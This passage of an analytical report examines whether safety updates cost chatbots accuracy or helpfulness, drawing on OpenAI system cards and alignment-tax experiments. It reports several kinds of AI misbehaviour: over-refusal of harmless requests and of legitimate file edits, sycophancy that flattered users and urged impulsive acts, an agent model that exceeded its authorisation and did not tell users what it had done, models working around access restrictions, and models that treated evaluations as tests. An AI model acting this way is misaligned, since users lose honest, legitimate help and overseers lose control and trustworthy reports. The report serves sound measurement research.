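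Kirgis and colleagues came closer than most to ruling out other explanations. In early October 2025, they repeated tests of GPT-5 that another researcher had run through the API in mid-August, shortly after the model's release. Both rounds used the alias gpt-5-chat-latest, the same 14 opening prompts and the same grader model. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o, also tested in both rounds, behaved much the same each time. A change in the grader or the simulated user should have affected GPT-4o's results too, so the change was almost certainly in GPT-5 or the system serving it.

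The change was also an improvement, which would fit the GPT-5 Instant update for people in distress that OpenAI announced on 3 October. But Kirgis and colleagues date their tests only to "early October", so they may have run them before the update, after it, or both. Daily statistical monitoring of the API with a few test questions could have shown when the behaviour changed, but not which part of the update was responsible.

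## Providers' own before-and-after measurements

A provider can avoid many of the problems outsiders face with repeated tests, because it has both versions of its chatbot and knows what it changed. OpenAI has published several such comparisons for ChatGPT. It also tries to match its tests to ordinary use. In the system card for the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, where the model reasons least before answering, because those settings account for the vast majority of use.

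The weakness of these comparisons is that the provider chooses the tests. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT did well on the tests OpenAI chose, but the company withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By May 2025, a year after GPT-4o arrived in ChatGPT, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The update that finished rolling out on 25 April made the model noticeably sycophantic, so that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde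 más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

OpenAI made this update to help the model make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. It was not a safety update, and it accidentally made the chatbot less safe.

The accident happened in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

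An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose that the total reward for an answer is

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

where *w* is the weight on users' approval. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If *w* is 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each add 0.2 to *w*, starting from zero, would look fine separately and would train a flatterer together. OpenAI did not give its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

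Before the launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of skills such as mathematics, programming and chat. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users, so a model that was too agreeable to well-meaning users could pass them. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in the model's behaviour also spent time talking to it. Some of them thought it felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user data than to these staff members' impressions, and launched the update.

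A/B tests are a poor way to detect flattery because people enjoy being flattered. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in Science in March 2026, in which 2,400 participants preferred flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right. The GPT-4o update's flattery may therefore have improved the A/B test result that led OpenAI to launch it.

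By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It said it would announce even small updates in future and list their known limitations.

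OpenAI's account is unusually frank, but it contains no sycophancy scores for either version, so readers can't tell how much worse the model became or whether the restored version was much better than the other updates OpenAI had made to GPT-4o.

### GPT-5 and people in distress

The GPT-5 Instant update of 3 October 2025 was a safety update, and OpenAI measured it in more detail. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, and it reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of what it wanted. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, compares the new version with that of 15 August. The comparison covers only the model, not the rerouting of sensitive chats that OpenAI announced at the same time.

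For the safety tests, a language model checked each reply for content that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI's "not_unsafe" score is the share of replies that passed. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | 15 August | 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis or mania: replies that passed | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT: replies that passed | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, intent: replies that passed | 87.4% | 93.3% |
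| Self-harm, instructions: replies that passed | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Extremism: replies that passed | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Jailbreaks about violence: replies that passed | 94.2% | 96.8% |
| Factual questions: correct answers | 46% | 44% |
| Factual questions: hallucinated answers | 49% | 52% |

The model improved in 12 of the 13 categories of forbidden content and got worse by less than one point in the other, extremism. It also resisted jailbreaks better in all four categories tested, by one to three points. OpenAI had aimed the update at distress, so the smaller gains on subjects such as hate and sexual content may have been a side benefit of the same training.

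The two largest gains need careful interpretation because OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. It warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Such tests leave plenty of room for a new model to improve, but they may contain few of the cases in which the new model does worse. Even so, a rise from 27 to 93 per cent is too large to dismiss. The tests by Kirgis and colleagues point the same way, although some or all of them may have been run before the update.

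OpenAI did measure one possible decline in performance, using SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions with short answers. The updated model's accuracy fell by two points, and its rate of made-up answers rose by three. With this many questions, chance alone would usually produce a difference of about one point, so the fall in accuracy is borderline, while the rise in made-up answers is probably real.

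These figures also help to distinguish lost accuracy from over-refusal. If both are shares of all the questions, the model left about 5 per cent unanswered in August and about 4 per cent in October. It attempted slightly more questions in October and got more of them wrong, so extra caution can't explain the result. It is unclear whether the safety training does, because the addendum does not discuss the decline and OpenAI may have changed other things in the seven weeks between the two versions.

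OpenAI published no test of over-refusal in the addendum, and its main safety measure, "not_unsafe", does not detect it. A chatbot that refused every request would score 100 per cent, and one that gave a crisis hotline number to everyone who complained about a bad day at work might too. To measure over-refusal, OpenAI would have needed to test each version on harmless but emotional conversations, such as a widow asking for help with a eulogy, and count how often it changed the subject to the user's mental health. The addendum supports the claim that ChatGPT became safer for people in distress, but it has no data on how the update affected people who were sad but not in distress.

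### Warning signs across conversations

In May 2026 OpenAI went further and tested whether a safety change had made ordinary chats worse. The change addressed cases in which signs of danger appear gradually, over one long conversation or several separate ones. It combined new training with the safety summaries, which carry facts about a serious risk from one conversation into another.

According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. When warning signs were in separate conversations, the improvements for GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, were 39 and 52 per cent respectively.

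These percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI left out the starting rates. A 50 per cent improvement could be a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90 per cent. If OpenAI means that the share of safe responses rose by half, that share must have started at 67 per cent or less, since otherwise it would have ended above 100 per cent. At least a third of the responses in its long suicide and self-harm conversations would then have fallen short before the update. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so the share of responses that fell short in ordinary use was probably much lower.

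To check whether the summaries made ordinary responses worse, OpenAI compared everyday chats with and without them. It described the responses as "broadly comparable" and found no meaningful difference in which ones users preferred. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of the summaries, but it leaves out the training that came with them. It is also a poor test for over-refusal among the users most likely to experience it. For example, someone who mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday might ask on Thursday how much paracetamol to give a feverish child and get a needlessly guarded answer. Such cases are so rare among everyday chats that they would hardly affect an average.

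OpenAI also had the summaries rated in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score suggests that some summaries contained mistakes, which could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously to a user who had said nothing alarming. A useful next test would insert false summaries and count how many harmless requests ChatGPT then refused.

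### Two updates to free ChatGPT in October 2026

OpenAI changed the model behind free ChatGPT twice in October 2026, and neither change was mainly for safety. The first replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-6 Luna and let the chatbot add charts, buttons and small interactive tools to its answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, covers various tests, including jailbreaks spread over several turns, simulated users in mental distress and cases that real users had flagged.

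Both GPT-6 models were more accurate than their GPT-5.6 predecessors on nearly every measure of factual accuracy and refused less often, according to *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. They also resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the card recorded regressions in tests on self-harm, gore and sexual content. On a test of whether the model avoids encouraging emotional reliance in users under 18, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.927 and GPT-6 Luna 0.734. If these scores are the share of replies that passed, the failure rate rose from about 7 to 27 per cent.

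This came seven weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which the company had promoted partly for its safeguards against emotional dependence, according to Mint. Those safeguards may include filters or other features outside the model, so the score does not show what a teenager would have experienced. It does show that a provider can make a model less safe while improving it in other ways. Training GPT-6 Luna to refuse less may also have made it less strict with teenagers, but OpenAI changed too much between the two models to conclude that from the scores.

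GPT-6 Luna also gave much longer answers, with the average on HealthBench Professional, a set of clinical questions, rising from 2,920 to 5,289 characters. Three weeks later, OpenAI updated the model again to make its answers shorter and less flattering. The update of 29 October reached people on the free and Go plans and those who use ChatGPT without signing in. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only after they had used up their allowance of GPT-6 messages.

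OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a document on this version, *Addendum to GPT-6 Luna System Card: October 29, 2026 Update*. Infobae reported its main figures:

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a health answer, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
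| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

Answers became about 12 per cent shorter, and every health score fell. HealthBench uses criteria written by doctors, so a shorter answer can lose marks by leaving something out. But the main score fell by 2.2 points even after OpenAI adjusted it for length. The three-point drop on MentalHealthBench is unlikely to be due to chance. The new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97 points, and if the old version's was similar, the drop is a little more than twice the standard error of the difference.

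The new version also made more factual errors on all six measures that OpenAI used. OpenAI showed these results only in a chart, without exact figures. On every measure, the 29 October version still made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that free users had in September. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Luna gave 62 per cent fewer answers containing a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant in an internal test of financial, medical and legal questions. Free ChatGPT was therefore probably more accurate in November than in early summer, but less accurate than in mid-October.

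This decline came from a change of style. The update of 29 October asked for brevity and kept the same safeguards as on 7 October, so the decline should not be counted as an effect of safety measures. But OpenAI announced its new violence-prevention rules the next day, and anyone who had read the news and noticed worse health answers in early November could easily have blamed those rules.

Less flattery can still make a chatbot safer, as the GPT-4o episode showed, so the update may have been worth some lost accuracy. OpenAI did not publish the evidence needed to judge that. According to the technology site Mixed, cited by Infobae, OpenAI's announcement included no example conversations or comparative results on flattery. The public can therefore see several of the update's drawbacks but has no measurement of its main intended benefit.

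### Gains in safety and ability together

OpenAI reported improvements in both safety and performance in November. GPT-6.2 began replacing GPT-6 as the main model for ordinary chats on ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans on 23 November, though users could still choose GPT-6. In difficult conversations with users under 18, the new model followed OpenAI's safety policies 91–94 per cent of the time, up from 77–80 per cent, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026). Its score for following complex instructions rose from 62.5 to 78.1 per cent, and for understanding images from 47.4 to 71.7 per cent.

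These figures show that a model can become safer for teenagers and more capable at the same time, although the other improvements may have hidden a loss of capability from the safety training. The rollout excluded the free plan, so teenagers on that plan did not get the improvement at that point.

The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks. In response, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse before releasing them. If the adjustment made the models stricter, they probably also refuse some harmless requests they would otherwise have answered, such as a biology student's question about a virus. This effect can't be measured by comparing the released versions. It would require testing GPT-6.2 with and without the adjustment, using questions from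 people with legitimate reasons to ask.

### Staying within scope and "laziness"

OpenAI has acknowledged a different trade-off in models that carry out long tasks for a user, such as operating software. In late September 2026, it decided not to release one such model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told journalists that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

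Jain was talking about the balance between staying within the scope of a task and avoiding "laziness", meaning that a model gives up too easily when it meets an obstacle. Suppose a user asks the model to update a website and the saved password doesn't work. A lazy model stops without trying the official reset page or asking for help. A model that exceeds its scope might search the user's private email for another password. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor, Jain said, but it did not meet OpenAI's standard for staying within its authorisation or for telling users what it had done.

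Her remark is good evidence that OpenAI's own staff see a real conflict, since a company gains little by admitting one. But she gave no figures, and the model was never released to the public. A conflict between persistence and obedience in these tasks also does not imply that a safety update makes ChatGPT worse at answering questions about history or tax.

OpenAI has published results for one side of this trade-off. In October, it tested how often the GPT-6 models worked around access restrictions. GPT-6 Sol did so in 28 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Luna in 15.9 per cent, both less often than the GPT-5.6 models, 华尔街见闻 reported. A model that gave up at every obstacle would get a perfect result on this test. To show whether the improvement reduced performance, OpenAI would also need to report the share of permitted tasks that each model finished.

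Delaying a model's release has a downside too, because users have to wait for its improvements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company's newer safety requirements slow its releases. A before-and-after test of ChatGPT cannot measure this loss, because the people affected did not have the better model during the delay.

### How far to trust the figures

OpenAI's unfavourable results are easier to believe than its favourable ones, because it had no obvious reason to invent the extra factual errors in GPT-6 Luna or the lower score with teenagers. The favourable results deserve more scrutiny, partly because OpenAI writes the policies, trains the model to follow them and designs many of the tests of whether it does. A model can do well on such tests by learning what OpenAI considers a good answer, which is useful only if OpenAI is right.

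Honest mistakes are also hard for outsiders to find. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) corrected the HealthBench results in the system card for GPT-6 Astra because it had set up the earlier tests incorrectly. It deserves some credit for disclosing this. On the same day, it noted that it had changed some alignment tests and published new results for GPT-6 Astra on the revised versions. Without that information, readers could have mistaken the effects of the new tests for a change in the models.

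A newer problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI reported in its October card that the GPT-6 models often justified forbidden actions by citing the artificial setting. Most often, they mistook the situation for a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, and so ignored a genuine restriction as if an attacker had written it. Recognising a test made the models look worse here but could make them look better in other tests, and OpenAI conceded that it does not know how closely such results match behaviour in real use.

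Measuring real conversations avoids this problem but creates others. In 2026 OpenAI said that the share of ChatGPT's health answers that its monitors flagged for a possible factual problem had fallen by 71 per cent in two months. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* points out that OpenAI had not published the results for outside review. The questions people asked may have changed over that time, and the monitors can miss wrong answers. OpenAI could check for both by having doctors grade a random sample of each month's answers, flagged or not.

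Outside tests can also cover parts of the product that a provider's model tests miss, such as the parental alerts in ChatGPT for Teens. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas. No alert arrived within an hour even after an explicit disclosure of a crisis, according to Mint, and in three categories of severe harm the product missed the group's target of detecting 95 per cent of cases. A test that scores only the model's replies would not detect a missing alert, so OpenAI could accurately report that the model had responded well to a suicidal teenager even if the teenager's parents were never alerted.

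## Experiments on what safety training costs

A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of safety training, which comparing two ChatGPT versions usually can't do. Researchers give a copy of a model safety training and nothing else, then run the same tests on the original and the copy. Anyone with enough computing power can do this with an open model, whose weights are available to download.

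*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the difference between the two results:

tax = score before safety training − score after it

The scores come from general tests of subjects such as mathematics and science. Published results range from small gains in ability (a negative tax) to a loss of almost 40 points (a positive tax), and much of that spread seems to come from how the researchers trained their models.

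### The first measurements

GPT-3 had learned only to continue a piece of text, so it might reply to an instruction with more instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained it to do what people asked, producing InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate and ranked the answers it produced. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

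People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85 per cent of the time. But the reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. They worried that a high tax would tempt people to use models that were more capable but less aligned.

They reduced it by adding a term to the quantity that training tries to maximise. Leaving out the averaging over many examples, that quantity is

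reward(x, y) − β × log[p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)] + γ × log p_new(t)

Here *x* is a user's prompt and *y* is the model's answer. The first term is the reward model's score. The second term penalizes the model for drifting away from its earlier answers, where p_new is the probability the model now gives to *y*, p_old is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the size of the penalty. The third term, which is the addition, rewards the model for still predicting a passage *t* well, where *t* comes from the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on and γ sets the term's weight.

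The model therefore continued training on its old task while it learned the new one. This reduced the performance losses on every test, and the model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which tests the ability to choose the most plausible ending to a passage. It still scored lower than GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation. Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising β instead, but that greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

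InstructGPT is weak evidence that safety rules make models less capable, though people often cite it for that. OpenAI had not trained the model to refuse anything, and the drop in performance that Ouyang and colleagues measured came from teaching it to follow instructions. They let the model carry out harmful requests, and when told to be toxic, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest alignment steps did not harm the performance of large models. The following year, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described how Anthropic trained models of many sizes to be helpful and to turn down harmful requests. The small models got worse on a wide range of tests. The two largest, with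 13 and 52 billion weights, did better than before when a test gave no worked examples and as well as before when it gave some. Models that had already specialised in programming also got better at it.

Bai and colleagues suggest that large models are less prone to "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites old skills. They also warn that extrapolating from small models could lead to the wrong conclusion. Size probably isn't the whole explanation, though, since OpenAI's models had up to 175 billion weights. The two teams also used mostly different tests, and HellaSwag, one of the few they shared, is the one on which OpenAI's remedy worked best.

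Both teams compared their assistants with raw models that had not been trained to answer questions. Some of Anthropic's gain may have come from the model learning to understand what it was being asked to do, which is roughly how Bai and colleagues explain the improvement in programming. A provider that updates a chatbot starts from a model that already follows instructions, so it can't expect to get that gain again.

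### A "safety tax" on reasoning models

Reasoning models, which became widespread after OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of giving such a model its safety training last. Their method adds safety training to a finished model, so it is closer to a post-release safety update than the 2022 experiments were.

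The researchers fine-tuned three open models with 32 billion weights each, all built from the same ordinary chat model. Each was trained on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe replies, and the researchers tried two sets of replies. In DirectRefusal, which they made, every reply contained the same short thought followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, which other researchers had made, each reply began with lengthy reasoning. Training on DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight powerful chips.

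The table shows the results for one of the models, s1.1-32B. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA has difficult science questions, and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Stage of training | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
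| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it reduced the model's accuracy by an average of 31 points, leaving it less accurate than before it was trained to reason. SafeChain reduced accuracy by about seven points and only halved the harmful answers. The SafeChain losses are less certain because AIME has just 30 questions, and correct answers there fell from 12 to nine. The drop on MATH500 is about twice what chance would typically produce.

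The SafeChain paper reported that training on its dataset could improve some reasoning scores as well as safety. Huang and colleagues dispute this because all three of their scores fell. They concluded that a trade-off seemed unavoidable in models trained in this order.

Results for the other two models complicate that conclusion. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only one point, which is two questions. On LIMO-32B it lowered the score by eight points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. Since LIMO-32B became no safer, its loss of accuracy can't have been the result of greater safety. The reverse can happen too, since reasoning training had unintentionally made all of these models more willing to help with harm.

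### Later attempts to avoid the loss

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found an even larger safety tax in a smaller model, then removed most of it. They suspected that the safety examples did harm because another model or a person had written them, so fine-tuning taught the model to imitate that writing style as well as to refuse. They therefore had the model rewrite each example in its own words and trained it on the results, keeping the original wording where the rewrite rambled.

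In November, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a different method in *SAVeR²*. They used reinforcement learning, mixed mathematics and programming problems with the harmful requests, and adjusted each training step so that it would not undo the model's reasoning. The table shows some of both teams' results. Each team averaged its own set of tests, so one team's results are not directly comparable with the other's.

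| Model and training | Reasoning score, before → after | Safety score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 7 billion weights, DirectRefusal as written | 57.8 → 18.5 | 38.3 → 99.5 |
| Same model, DirectRefusal reworded | 57.8 → 48.7 | 38.3 → 96.3 |
| Same model, reworded, small add-on trained | 57.8 → 59.2 | 38.3 → 98.7 |
| Xie and colleagues, 32 billion, as written | 68.4 → 47.0 | 27.6 → 97.0 |
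| Xie and colleagues, 32 billion, reworded | 68.4 → 60.1 | 27.6 → 93.9 |
| Sun and colleagues, 1.5 billion | 45.9 → 47.4 | 31.0 → 82.7 |
| Sun and colleagues, 7 billion | 65.5 → 64.8 | 44.0 → 92.8 |

The third row shows the most striking result. Xie and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only a small set of extra ones, using a method called QLoRA that needs relatively little computing power. The model became almost completely safe on their tests, with no measurable loss of performance. However, the comparison run, which used QLoRA with the original wording, seems to have gone wrong. The model's scores on three of the four safety tests were the same to the decimal place as before training, and the fourth barely changed, which suggests that the model learned almost nothing. The experiment therefore shows that a model can become safe without a measurable loss of performance, but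 not that the rewording was responsible.

Rewording the examples also let more attacks succeed. On a set of jailbreaks, the 32-billion-parameter model gave safe replies 91.6 per cent of the time with the original examples and 82.0 per cent with the reworded ones. Rewording may have preserved part of the model's ability by making it less safe.

Sun and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the tax. Their averages largely support this, especially at 14 billion weights, where the reasoning score rose by half a point. Results on individual tests are more mixed. At 7 billion weights, the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 39.8 to 33.7 per cent, and gains on other tests made up for less than half of that. They also applied the method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6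 to 85.3 per cent. The loss is small, but MMLU is the only general test they list for this model, which is the closest in size to a commercial chatbot of those they tested.

Safety training can also start earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI to the data used in a model's first stage of training, and calls the effect on general ability marginal. A provider can only do this when building a new model, so it doesn't help when a chatbot already in use needs an urgent change.

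### Why a model might lose ability

Forgetting is the best-supported explanation. Training on refusals changes the same weights that the model uses for mathematics, and it doesn't reward the model for preserving its mathematical ability. This would explain why practice on old material helped InstructGPT, and why a small add-on did so little damage. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging, a remedy that combines a model's weights from before and after alignment training, worked best in an earlier comparison of methods. That result also fits the forgetting explanation, because merging partly restores the old weights.

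Sun and colleagues turn the idea into geometry. At each step, the training data indicate a direction in which to move the weights, called a gradient. Let *s* be the direction that would most improve safety and *r* the direction that would most improve reasoning. If the two point partly against each other, their inner product ⟨s, r⟩ is negative, and a step towards safety makes reasoning worse. The method then replaces *s* with

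s′ = s − (⟨s, r⟩ / ‖r‖²) × r

which removes only the part of *s* that opposes *r*. For example, with just two weights, suppose that reasoning would improve along (1, 0) and safety along (−1, 2). The inner product is −1, so the corrected step is (−1, 2) + (1, 0) = (0, 2). The model still moves towards safety by the full amount on the second weight and leaves the first alone. When the two directions don't conflict, *s* stays as it is.

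The guarantee holds only for very small steps, and only for the kind of reasoning in the practice problems. A skill missing from those problems, such as translation, has no *r* to protect it. The correction also helped less than the mathematics might suggest. When Sun and colleagues left it out for a model with 7 billion weights, MATH-500 fell from 93.1 to 90.6 per cent and LiveCodeBench from 33.7 to 32.5. Leaving out the practice problems lowered MATH-500 by the same amount and LiveCodeBench by three times as much, so practice seems to have been at least as important as the correction.

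A more specific version of the same explanation is that unfamiliar wording in the training examples lowers performance. Xie and colleagues trained models on 100, 300 and 600 of the original DirectRefusal examples. As the number rose, the model's answers to mathematics problems resembled its earlier ones less, and accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 per cent. When they used 600 examples and increased the share that were reworded from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 per cent. The trend is convincing, but both experiments apparently included a run with 600 examples and none reworded, and accuracy was 16.4 per cent in one and 29.0 per cent in the other. Differences of ten points between single runs may therefore mean little.

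Huang and colleagues had guessed the same cause. A DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's replies, and the DeepSeek model in their experiment was the one that lost only a point.

A third possibility is that refusal examples teach a model to stop thinking early. DirectRefusal, which has short fixed thoughts, lowered s1.1-32B's accuracy over four times as much as SafeChain did. But the two datasets differ in other ways, and accuracy losses in later results don't correspond to the length of the thoughts. R1-ACT, a safety dataset in which the model works through a request in three steps, reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy almost as much as DirectRefusal did (37 points against 39). Xie and colleagues also cite work by Zhang and colleagues that found a better balance between safety and performance with shorter reasoning. A direct test would measure how much reasoning a model writes on mathematics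 problems before and after safety training, then make the trained model think for longer and check whether its accuracy recovers.

Finally, a model may learn to refuse requests based on surface features, such as a word or phrase, rather than the consequences of answering. Xie and colleagues found that training on ten examples raised the share of safe replies from 38 per cent to between 88 and 98 per cent. Ten examples are too few to teach the difference between dangerous and harmless chemistry. Xie and colleagues think that the model already had this knowledge and that the examples activated a habit of refusing. The trained models relied heavily on stock sentences such as "I should not answer this question".

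Xie and colleagues use these stock sentences to explain why the models' answers to mathematics problems shared so little wording with their old ones. If they are right, some of the lost accuracy may come from models responding with a safety message instead of trying to solve the problem. The reasoning score alone does not separate these refusals from failed attempts, but counting the refusals among the wrong answers would.

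Researchers have also found parts of some models that are linked to refusing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, says this supports the idea that safety training often changes behaviour more than knowledge, but cautions that it doesn't prove the model's reasoning is unaffected.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal needs its own tests, because a model can keep its high mathematics scores and still refuse harmless requests. Röttger and colleagues published one of the best known, XSTest, in 2024. They wrote 250 harmless prompts of ten types that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. They also wrote 200 harmful prompts that resemble the harmless ones, so a model that reacts only to words such as "kill" will treat both groups alike.

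XSTest is small enough for a developer to train against, and its prompts are fairly easy for newer models. OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues introduced in the same year, is much larger. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded harmful, and used other models to filter out any that were still dangerous. This gave them about 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000, and they added 600 harmful requests for comparison. Across dozens of models, those that refused more harmful requests mostly refused more harmless ones too. But the study compared finished products, and a cautious company may have chosen to refuse more of both.

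In a controlled experiment, Sun and colleagues tested seven versions of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, six of which had different safety training. The first column of the table below averages false refusals over XSTest and two similar tests.

| Version | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
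| R1-ACT | 49.3% | 78.8% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1% |

All the versions that became very safe also refused many more harmless requests, though some refused far more than others that were equally safe. STAR-1 was both safer than R1-ACT and less prone to false refusals, so R1-ACT's users would have lost more helpful answers without being better protected. For the model in the last row, Sun and colleagues added harmless requests that looked dangerous and rewarded the model for recognising and answering them. This halved the false refusals but lowered safety by three points. The model still refused more than one in five harmless requests, almost five times as many as before its safety training.

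This also affects how to read the paper's claim about eliminating the tax. The safety scores reported beside the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning results match those of the version trained without harmless examples, which refused almost half of the harmless requests. Users would probably see those refusals as a loss.

Xie and colleagues also found that including harmless examples in the training data reduced false refusals. Their model answered 81 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on the full R1-ACT set, which includes some harmless examples, but 44 per cent after training on ten R1-ACT examples that were all harmful. On their model, however, R1-ACT caused far fewer false refusals than STAR-1, the opposite of what Sun and colleagues found. The effect of a safety dataset on false refusals evidently varies from one model to another.

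Commercial models differ widely in how often they refuse biology research prompts. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested several models in May. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97 per cent of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 81 per cent, while Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused almost none. Opus 4.7 refused 92 per cent of the prompts even in the benign group. That group had only 12 prompts, each asked five times, so the exact figure is uncertain, and filters around the model may have caused some of the refusals. Still, Opus 4.7 clearly refused most of what the testers considered harmless biology. Changing the framing of the prompts raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from under 1 per cent to 87 per cent, as one would expect from a model that responds to surface features.

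Over-refusal can occur on tasks unrelated to any dangerous subject. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a test of how well AI agents do machine-learning research, reports that in April Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook the files it was supposed to edit for suspicious third-party code, refused to change them, and got no work done. To prevent this, the researchers added a general note to the instructions for every model.

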